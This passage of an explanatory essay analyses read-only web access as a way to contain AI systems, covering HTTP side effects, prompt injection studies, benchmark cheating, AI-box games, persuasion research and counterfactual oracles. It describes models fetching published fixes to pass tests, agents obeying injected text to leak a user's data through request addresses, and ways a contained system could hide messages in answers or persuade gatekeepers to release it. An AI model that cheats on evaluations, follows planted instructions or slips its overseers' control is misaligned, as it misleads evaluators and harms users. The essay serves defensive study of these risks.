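A delete link is a mistake, but many sites deliberately change something on every read. The most common change is a new line in the server's log. The standard allows this even though, according to the RFC Editor's text, the log could fill up and bring the server down. Many sites also count views. Gruber (2005) complained that the accelerator would ruin those counts by requesting pages that nobody then viewed, and compared it to ordering one of everything from a take-out menu and then deciding what to eat.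 One of Bicking's readers pointed out that Google's own advertising links had side effects too.

Reading can also change what a site shows its users afterwards. On most bulletin boards, opening a topic marks its messages as read, so a program that opens every topic marks every message as read, as *google web accelerator and the dangers of prefetching* observed. Web mail also marks messages as read when they are opened. Bicking thought this was a case where the request clearly should be a GET and clearly should have a side effect. Another developer, commenting on Signal v. Noise, had built systems that locked a record for everyone else when someone opened it to edit, so a prefetching program would have locked every record.

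The standard allows such changes partly because it cannot prevent them. The 1999 version said this directly, and added that some sites consider the side effects of a GET request a feature. A ban would also rule out logs, which help site owners find faults and notice attacks. Under the more practical test that Nottingham gives developers in *Building Protocols with HTTP*, handling a GET request should not have side effects "that might be significant to the client", because software often resends failed GET requests. If a GET request ordered a book, a bad connection could result in two orders. Logging is exempt because a duplicate log entry does not harm the client.

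Containing an AI system requires a different test, because the effects that matter most are those on other people. A change that is insignificant to the client can still be visible to outsiders. Usually only a site's staff can read its log, but anyone can see a public view counter. In Lampson's terms, a public counter is a storage channel. Banning the AI system from writing does not close this channel, because the site itself updates the counter whenever someone reads the page.

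### A new read request with a body

GET can be impractical for long or complicated searches because the whole question has to fit into the address. Developers often use POST instead, but then nobody else can tell from the request that it only reads. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a method called QUERY, which carries the question in the request's body, as POST does, but is officially safe, as GET is. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, published it in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first stage of an official standard. According to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026), QUERY is the first new standard method since 2010.

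Calling a read request "safe" describes only what the client asks for, and the server may still create new pages on the website in response. For example, it can store the results at their own address so that the client can fetch them again later.

QUERY also gives a reading program more room to send information out. Software that handles web addresses should accept addresses of up to at least 8,000 bytes, but much of it sets some upper limit, and putting the information in the request's body avoids those limits. Reschke and colleagues note that servers and relays are more likely to log addresses than bodies, which they present as an advantage for sensitive searches. But an operator who checks on an AI system by reading a log of the addresses it requested might not see what the system asked.

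### What a filter on request types can check

A request-type filter between an AI system and the web checks the method of each request and passes only those it allows. A filter that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS will block QUERY until somebody adds it, while one that allows every method the standard classes as safe will let QUERY through.

The filter has to be able to read each request's method. Most web traffic is now encrypted, and a relay normally handles it by opening a tunnel to the server and forwarding data in both directions without reading it. The relay can identify the server but can't detect whether a request inside the tunnel is a GET or a DELETE. To check the method, the operator must either decrypt the traffic at the filter or build the check into the software that sends the requests.

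On sites that follow the standard, a filter that can see the method stops a system from posting comments, uploading files, editing pages or deleting anything. Public pages probably follow the standard fairly well, because crawlers and prefetching browsers constantly test them. Pages behind a login are tested much less, and the accelerator did most of its damage there. An operator can therefore reduce the risk considerably by not giving the system any logins, though the damage to Instiki shows that public pages can have the same fault.

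The filter will still make mistakes in both directions. It blocks a search that changes nothing if the site handles it with POST, and it allows a GET request that deletes a page. Inspecting the request more closely can't correct either mistake, because the effect depends on a program on somebody else's server. Google's question-mark rule was an unreliable way to guess the effect from the address. Testing the address first doesn't solve the problem either, because the test is itself a request that could trigger the deletion, and the site's owner can change the program the next day.

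The accelerator caused damage without having any goal that a restriction could block, so a read-only scheme can fail by accident as well as through deliberate escape. It also did not understand the links it followed. An AI system that reads the words on a page can usually tell what "delete this" means, so it could avoid the link or follow it on purpose. If it followed the link, the filter would receive only another GET request.

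## What an AI system takes in when it reads

A read-only scheme filters the types of request an AI system can send, but it doesn't restrict what the system receives, because its purpose is to give the system information. The system may infer things from this material that its operators never meant to reveal. It may also find the answer to a problem it was supposed to solve itself, or find and follow instructions from a stranger.

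### What a system can infer

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks restricting input last among its limits on information, because operators can't tell how much an input reveals. The reasoning starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces given data. An ideal reasoner would favour simple explanations of what it reads, giving each a weight of about 2^−*K*, where *K* is the explanation's length in bits. An explanation ten bits shorter would therefore count about a thousand times as much. Nobody can compute these weights exactly, but a superintelligence would approximate them better than its operators could.

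Suppose a user asks a contained oracle a single question: what is the dose of a common antibiotic for a child who weighs 18 kg? She writes in English and gives the weight in kilograms, so she is probably not American. The child is probably about five. She can get antibiotics but is asking a machine for the dose, so perhaps she has no doctor nearby or is testing the system. A better reasoner might infer more from her phrasing or the choice of drug, and she could not list in advance everything it might infer.

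The argument goes too far if it implies that a clever enough system could infer anything. Suppose the laboratory door has a four-digit code that a machine picked at random. The question about the antibiotic does not depend on the code, so all 10,000 codes are as likely after the question as before it, however intelligent the oracle is. In information theory, if *X* is the fact the system wants, *Y* is what it reads and *Z* is what it concludes from reading, then

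I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*),

where I(*X*; *Y*) is the average number of bits that *Y* carries about *X*, given what the system already knew. Better reasoning can bring the left side closer to the right, but it can't raise the right side, which for the door code is zero. A text also can't carry more bits than it takes to store, so a question of 100 characters at 8 bits each carries at most 800 bits about anything. A well-informed system can still do a lot with 800 bits, because a small clue may settle which of several possibilities is true.

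Withholding input therefore protects some facts, though operators may not know which ones. For example, a door code based on a birthday is easier to infer than a random one. The Oracle AI paper makes an exception for "certain closed situations", in which operators could presumably tell how much they were revealing. It also finds one good use for restricting input. If several differently built oracles answer the same question without knowing one another's motives, they are unlikely to settle on the same lie.

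Current models try to guess secrets they can't read. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed its records of AI agents attempting Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text. All 14 models in this part of the review tried to guess the string from the wording or other clues on at least one of 40 puzzles, and none guessed correctly. A stronger model might do better when the string is a phrase that fits the puzzle, but not when it is random.

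Medical exam questions show a similar gap between having clues and having the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked an agent's provisional answers as it searched the web. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, its accuracy rose from 19% to 79% in the step after it opened a page with both the question and the answer. When the page had the question or its source text but not the answer, accuracy rose only from 14% to 26%. These figures are noisy because the researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet offered an answer. They also depend on how well this one agent reasons, and a better one might have inferred more from the same pages.

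Unlike an oracle, a system with read-only access can fetch what it can't infer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an agent that had to repair a 2019 bug in a program called jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the test machine had a newer copy of jq in which the bug no longer appeared. It concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug, and this pushed it towards searching for the fix instead of writing one. The clue carried about one bit of information, which was too little to work out the repair by reasoning but enough to suggest that a repair existed and was worth looking for.

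### Looking up the answer

Developers often test coding models on real bugs from public software projects. People have already fixed these bugs, so the fixes are on the web and sometimes in the change history that comes with the project's files.

Jain measured how often this happens on one such test, SWE-bench Pro. A second AI model reviewed the records of 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max, without being told which attempts had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all attempts, Opus had found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had found the fix in the project's history.

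Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the test again. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Looked-up fixes had accounted for about 55 points of Opus's original score, but its score fell by only 14 points in the second test. Opus could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those bugs without looking up the fixes.

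Earlier measurements were far lower. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 0.3% of CAISI's runs on Cybench, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of bugs, succeeded by looking up the solution. Those runs used older models. On Jain's test, the older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point when Cursor closed off the sources, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. Attempts to cheat also increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

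The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI thinks a model's training has a large effect. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, across 475 runs each. These figures include attacks on systems outside the task as well as web searches for solutions. When AISI asked the models about the behaviour afterwards, their answers described it as wrong less than half the time.

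Training can also encourage the habit. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes how a model in training at the AI company Poolside improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, which put it at the top of the public ranking. The team was suspicious because the model had not improved on other tests, and found that the test files still contained the projects' later history, where the model could read the answers. Training of this kind strengthens any behavior that raises the score, so when answers are readable, it rewards the model for looking for them.

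Search agents do the same with exam questions. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the exam with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts data for AI research. In one case, an agent replaced its own calculated answer with the published one. Blocking Hugging Face reduced accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%, although copies may remain elsewhere on the web.

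Limiting an AI system to selected sources keeps it from finding the answers to a test only if those sources don't contain them. Wang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Another agent, Valyu, opened no such pages, apparently because it searches selected collections such as the medical database PubMed. But on a different test, whose questions came from PubMed articles, Valyu opened such pages for 78% of the questions.

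For containment, the agents' behaviour matters more than the inflated scores it produced. If a test overstates a dangerous skill, operators will be more cautious than they need to be. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software a task required, but some used it to read the solution, which a ban on writing would not have prevented.

Evaluators who want to prevent a model from looking up the fix for a bug have to restrict what it can read. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models no network access and deletes all project history from after the bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Cursor's stricter setup still lets agents download software packages from approved sites, and Jain calls it a best-effort control. Allowing those downloads may well leave a gap, since CAISI had already caught OpenAI's o3 installing the latest version of a package and reading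 the repaired code inside it.

### Why a model may obey what it reads

Telephone switches once mixed data and commands in a similar way. They took commands as tones on the line that carried callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Databases had the same weakness. In an attack known as SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form meant for ordinary text. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

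The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach a language model as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes, rather than through separate channels. The model generates its output based on the whole sequence. Developers can put markers around the web page and train the model to treat everything inside them as data. A model trained this way will tend to do so, but the markers don't enforce it. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in material the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction.

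Telling the model to ignore every instruction in a document would make it much less useful. Someone who asks an assistant to install a program according to its manual wants it to follow the manual's instructions. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the agency warned developers they may never fully eliminate the problem and should concentrate on limiting the damage.

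### How a reading assistant leaks private data

Suppose an assistant may read its user's email and fetch web pages, but may not send or change anything. A stranger emails the user a message that instructs the assistant to take a fact from another email and request a page on the stranger's website, using an address that includes the fact. If the assistant follows the instructions, the fact ends up in the website's log, even though the assistant sent only a GET request and left the mailbox unchanged.

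The stranger and the assistant don't need to agree on a code in advance, because the instructions contain one. The assistant may treat the request as part of its job. Restricting the assistant to a fixed list of pages would slow the leak but not stop it, since its choice of page still carries information.

This leak requires a system that has access to private data, reads text from a stranger and has a way to send data out. A read-only rule alone removes none of these conditions. An assistant that reads only public pages can leak little beyond what its user has told it. An assistant with no web access can't leak data through a web request, although it still can through its answer to the user.

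### How often the attacks work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, with a $40,000 prize pool, to test how often models obey such text. In each of 41 scenarios, an AI agent had an ordinary task, such as checking email or reviewing code, and the contestant wrote part of one document the agent would read. An attempt succeeded only if the text made the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, the agent's final reply showed no sign of it. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

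All 13 models failed at least some of the time. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a 0.5% rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 140 attempts, if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, some tasks were much safer than others. No attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

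Of the texts that beat Opus 4.5, the strongest model, between 44% and 81% also worked on the other models, depending on the model. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. More capable models were only slightly more resistant overall, and with so few models that difference could be chance. Newer models can still be more resistant than their predecessors. In a rerun of 2,679 successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

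These rates don't directly measure the risk to a read-only assistant. The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker often wouldn't have. Many of the harmful actions also required permission to change something. In one scenario, the attacker wanted an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A read-only rule would have stopped the assistant from marking the message but not from leaving it out, so the user could still have missed the deadline.

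### Defences that failed

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules). Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates close to zero, but they had usually tested the defences against a fixed set of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

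Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Their programs proposed a text, scored the model's response, kept the most promising versions and revised them. More than 500 people also wrote attacks by hand. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them were Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text and tells the model to give it extra attention, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, although the success rate for a standard set of attacks had been as low as 1%.

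Other defences, which trained the model on examples of attacks, also failed. Meta's SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, was also tested in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. It was in a group of openly available models that were generally less robust than Claude and GPT.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be relied on regardless of an attacker's resources. A weak defence may still stop a casual attacker who reuses text from an old attack. It does much less to protect an assistant with access to valuable secrets, since an attacker has good reason to spend time and money on getting them.

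Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text from controlling its actions. For example, a read-only assistant could choose all the pages it will request before reading any of them, so that no page could influence the next request. But then it could not follow a useful reference it found on the first page, and following references is a large part of what people want from a research assistant.

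## The answers that leave the system and the people who act on them

An assistant that picked all its pages in advance would still have to give its user an answer, and a read-only rule doesn't limit what that answer contains. If the user acts on it, the system has changed something in the outside world without having permission to.

### How an answer becomes an action

Suppose a company gives an AI system read-only access to its customer database and asks why invoices are going out late. The system answers that duplicate records are slowing the billing program and provides a short script to remove them. An employee runs the script under her own login, which has permission to delete records. If the script also deletes some records that aren't duplicates, the system still hasn't broken the read-only rule, because the employee made the change.

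Plans work the same way, with people doing the work and providing the money. A forecast can affect events without recommending anything. If enough customers believe a forecast that a shop is about to close, they take their business elsewhere and the shop may close as a result.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from the problem that an AI in a perfect box can still affect the world, though only through its answers. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* likewise says that an oracle is not causally isolated because it has one channel for questions and another for answers.

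People often report doing what a chatbot suggested. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of this group said they had followed the advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said so. In a control group that had talked about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following advice, so some of the 76% may reflect a tendency to say yes when asked.

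People's accounts of what they did are weaker evidence than their choices with money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed the decision. The effect of an AI system's answer therefore depends on whether the person who reads it acts on it.

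### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky's AI-box games tested an extreme case, in which the AI talks only to persuade someone to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI in both 2002 games and won, first against Russell and then against McFadzean. Each gave up a small sum by releasing him, since he would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had kept him in the box.

Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in an email headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that the second game lasted about four hours. McFadzean, the gatekeeper, had to listen for only two but chose to continue. Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who had offered much larger stakes, winning the first and losing the next two. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites the fact that gatekeepers released the AI in three of the five games as a sign of what a more persuasive machine could do.

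Nobody outside the games knows what Yudkowsky said, because the rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. The day after that email, he gave his reason, which was that people who read a transcript would decide that it wouldn't have convinced them, but would find it harder to believe they are immune if they didn't know what happened.

Sceptics kept telling Yudkowsky that they could not imagine anything an AI might say that would make them release it. He wrote that the point of the games was to show they were wrong, and a single release is enough to do that. Russell and McFadzean had both expected to refuse, but a human talked them out of it, so failing to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists.

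The games can't show how often a real gatekeeper would give in, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the five gatekeepers were typical of the people who would do the job. The gatekeepers risked only a little money and some embarrassment, and Hal Finney, a programmer who followed the games, asked at the time how committed they had really been and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds.

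Some of the rules also help the AI player. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, and he may not consult real friends. If he tests a cure for cancer offered by the AI, the AI player decides how the test turns out. In a discussion of a later game, *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, one reader objected that he would respond to a real AI by thinking about it overnight and asking some other clever people, which the game doesn't allow. The AI player lost that game, and the gatekeeper found it uninteresting. In another, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player won.

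Other features make the game harder for the AI than reality would be. A human plays the AI and has no real bribes to offer, and the gatekeeper may just keep typing "no". The secrecy is probably the most serious weakness for anyone who wants to use the results, because an operator can't train gatekeepers to resist an argument that nobody will describe.

### What controlled experiments show about persuasion

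There is now better evidence on how well AI models persuade people of ordinary things. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

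Ordinary online workers shifted opinion by 4.7 points more than the non-political chat did. Elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions, shifted it by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups who talked to a human.

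In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Claude increased the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. This looks inconsistent with the lottery study, where advice changed nothing. One possible explanation is that here Claude had instructions to raise donations and a tested strategy for doing so.

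The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters they had since coached fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

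Participants were bad at noticing when those claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An operator therefore shouldn't count on noticing when a long, confident answer is wrong.

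The effects faded. When the researchers asked about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they no longer detected an effect on a new decision to give. This fading would be more reassuring about political campaigns than about containment, because a gatekeeper has to stay convinced only long enough to let the AI out.

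Persuasion outside the laboratory has been much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through such a conversation.

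*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar case using evidence from the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign used chatbots to canvass by text message, and only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied. Tadepalli calls persuasion in experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have volunteered their attention.

A gatekeeper is more like the experimental participant than the voter, because reading what the system writes is part of the job. That removes the main obstacle Kalla and Tadepalli identify. But the gatekeeper also knows that the system may be trying to manipulate her, and a system that tried to hide the attempt would be like Kalla's stealth chatbot, which achieved very little. On this evidence, current models persuade best when they do it openly and at length, and operators are most likely to notice the attempt under those same conditions.

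None of these experiments asked anyone to release an AI. The researchers also told the models to persuade, so the results measure the models' ability to persuade and not their inclination to do so. Changing people's opinions also doesn't reliably change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports that AI got people to sign real petitions and give money, but found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

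### Limiting what the system may say

An operator could try to make an AI less persuasive by limiting how much it writes, but the experiment with shorter, slower messages suggests that a moderate limit isn't enough. The restrictions cut the AI's words by about four-fifths but its effect on opinion by only about three-tenths, which left it about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

The proposal in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is far stricter, since it allows only "yes", "no" and "undetermined". A choice among three equally likely answers carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and no pattern of use can raise that average. So *n* replies carry at most

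*n* × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58*n* bits,

and 200 replies carry at most about 317. This is Lampson's fallback of capping a channel's capacity, applied to the answers.

The 200 answers hold 317 bits in total, enough for about 40 characters in ordinary computer storage. Two parties who shared an excellent language model could use it to compress roughly 60 words into the same number of bits. At that rate of compression, one 294-word reply of the kind Hackenburg and colleagues measured holds about 1,500 bits, nearly five times as much as all 200 answers.

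The practical limit is lower still. A person reading a column of yeses and noes won't decode 60 words from it unless she already knows the code and wants the message. The system can't raise a subject, offer a bargain or reply to an objection, because the operator asks all the questions. It can hide a message only in answers it is free to vary. If the operator can check 150 of the 200 answers, a system avoiding detection can use only the other 50, which can carry 79 bits. The operator should also release the replies at fixed times, because a system that controls its own delays can use them to send more information.

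More detailed answers use up the allowance faster. The Oracle AI paper considers letting the system give a probability to three significant figures. This is a choice among about 1,000 values, so it carries about 10 bits, over six times as much as a three-way answer. But the operator might otherwise need ten yes-or-no questions to learn the same thing, so the total number of bits released over the system's working life matters more than the size of any one reply.

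The paper also suggests a way to check the answers. The operator asks only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then, after the system has replied, picks a random sample and works those out in full. If one answer in 50 is false, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one false answer. If only one of 200 answers is false, checking 100 of them has a 50% chance of finding it.

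### One answer to a weighty question

A system may need only one lie to cause serious harm. Suppose engineers ask whether a damaged dam will hold through the night, and the system answers "yes". If the answer is false and the engineers believe it, people downstream may drown. Yet the reply carries no more than 1.58 bits, the same as an answer about tomorrow's lunch menu, because bits measure how far a reply narrows down the possible answers, not what depends on the answer.

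If an operator asks the system "Is it safe to connect you to the internet?" and intends to act on the reply, the system can get itself released with one word. Smaller decisions can also add up. If a ministry asked the system 200 times which of two research projects to fund and followed its answers, the system would steer a good part of the country's science, even if each choice looked defensible at the time. Limiting how much the system can output works well against argument and flattery, which need longer answers, but poorly when the operator has already decided to do whatever the answer recommends.

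Armstrong and O'Rourke build on output limits in a design they call the low-bandwidth oracle. The operator lists answers that she is satisfied could not lead to the system's release, and the system must choose from the list. To decide how long an answer may be, she has to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message. Nobody knows how to do that reliably, so a careful operator will set the limit low.

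The design also requires the system to care only about its reward for the current answer. A system that planned across several questions could give individually harmless replies that were dangerous together. Splitting a question between two oracles creates the same problem. Suppose the operator trusts messages of up to 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. She could ask each oracle for half of the answer. Each would choose from 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, some of which might be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if she can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before she starts the second.

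### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even an oracle limited to a short list of answers can affect the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine one that must name the company whose shares will rise most in the coming week. If investors believe it, they buy the shares and the price goes up. The oracle is then rewarded for correctly forecasting a result it helped cause. With 20 companies on the list, its answer carries about 4.3 bits of information.

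A forecast can harm people through the decisions based on it, even without any intention behind it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case from cancer care. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding treatment from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model separates the two groups of patients even better than before.

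*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar case, in which a model helps decide which patients go on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model gives stem-cell transplant patients less than a 10% chance of survival, doctors stop offering them the machine. Survival in that group may then fall further, and the hospital has no chance to discover that better machines would have saved some of them.

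Checking the forecasts against the results doesn't reveal this kind of harm, because the forecasts are right. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in their simplified setting, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it was useless for their decisions, because using it has not changed what happens to anyone. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of survival do survive.

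As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes, people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on the warning. A system rewarded for accuracy instead has an incentive to give answers that will come true, and the more freedom it has in wording them, the more easily it can find one.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to reward the system only when nobody reads its answer, a design they call a counterfactual oracle. Each question has a small chance of an "erasure", in which the operators never see the answer. An automatic scorer stores it, compares it with the actual outcome once that is known, and rewards the system according to how close the answer was. Otherwise, the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down before the operators read its answer.

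In symbols, let *F* be the quantity in question, *o* the system's answer and *E* the erasure. With a common scoring rule, the reward is −(*F* − *o*)² if *E* happens and 0 if it does not, so the expected reward is

P(*E*) × E[−(*F* − *o*)² | *E*].

The system maximizes its expected reward by setting *o* to the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. The answer's effects on readers don't enter the formula, because the reward is fixed at zero whenever someone reads it. An answer written to persuade the operators to release the system would earn no extra reward, and it would be less accurate in the cases where the answer is erased.

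Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with 26 invented companies whose profits depend partly on what investors read. If a company would make a profit of *b* without a forecast, and the oracle publicly predicts *p*, its actual profit is 0.7*b* + 0.6*p*. For example, if a company would make 6 without a forecast, and investors read the oracle's prediction of 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong.

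An ordinary oracle, rewarded for being right about what happens after people read its forecast, would look for a forecast that comes true once people act on it. Setting the forecast *p* equal to the resulting profit, 4.2 + 0.6*p*, gives *p* = 10.5. If the oracle predicts 10.5, investors respond and the company makes exactly that, but the forecast has raised the company's profit by 75%.

A counterfactual oracle given the same question, with a 1% chance of erasure, answers 6. The profit is 6 when the answer is erased, so answering 6 has an expected reward of zero, the best possible, while answering 10.5 has an expected reward of −0.01 × 4.5², or about −0.2. In the experiment, a small neural network learned to predict the profit in erased cases almost perfectly. Its error never went away in cases where people read the answer, because it was predicting the profit if nobody read it.

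Operators want that error when the answer serves as a warning. Suppose a town asks how many people will drown in next week's flood. A counterfactual oracle might answer 300, meaning that 300 people will drown if nobody hears the forecast. The town evacuates, and almost nobody drowns. An ordinary oracle would have had reason to look for a figure that stayed true after the town responded to it, which could be much less useful.

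A drawback of this scheme is that the erasures have to be real. If the oracle predicts that 300 people will drown, there is a one in 100 chance that nobody sees the answer. The operators must not ask a second oracle either, because the first could anticipate that and would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The town could still use its ordinary weather service, but it might well refuse to take part in the scheme for questions this serious. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version that avoids the problem by erasing answers only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Its answers then depend on how well that imagined world matches the real one.

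Erasures also limit which questions the operators can ask. The automatic scorer must measure the result without human help, so "How much profit will this company make by March?" is suitable, but "What is a good policy on housing?" is not. A question about whether a medical treatment works is suitable only if somebody tries the treatment even when the answer is erased. The system learns nothing from answers that people read, so at a 1% erasure rate it learns from only about one question in 100. If the system could tamper with the scorer, it could score well without predicting anything.

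Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the system is a reward-maximiser and that it can affect the world only through its answer. Read-only web access breaks the second assumption. In an erased case, the operators hide the answer, but the websites the system visited have still logged its requests and counted its visits. The system can earn a reward only in such a case, so if a request could nudge the outcome towards the forecast, the system would again have a reason to make it. To prevent this incentive, the operators would have to supply everything the system reads without letting it send any outside requests.

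## Stricter versions: copies, one-way links and lists of permitted sites

From loosest to strictest, operators can give an AI system a list of permitted sites, an intermediary that fetches pages for it, a stored copy of the pages, a link that carries data only inwards, or no connection at all. The first two still let requests out but limit where they go or who sends them. Under the other three, the system can't send outside requests, so it can read only what people bring it. The stricter designs leak less through reading, but they leave the system with fewer or older sources.

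### Lists of permitted sites

An allow-list needs a filter to enforce it, and the filter has to run where the AI system can't alter it. Anthropic runs this filter for its coding agent, Claude Code, in a separate program outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs.

The email assistant described earlier leaked a fact by requesting a page on a stranger's website. An allow-list blocks that request unless the stranger's site is on the list. But the listed sites still log each request, count views and carry out any deletion that a badly built link triggers, so the operators depend on every listed site working as expected.

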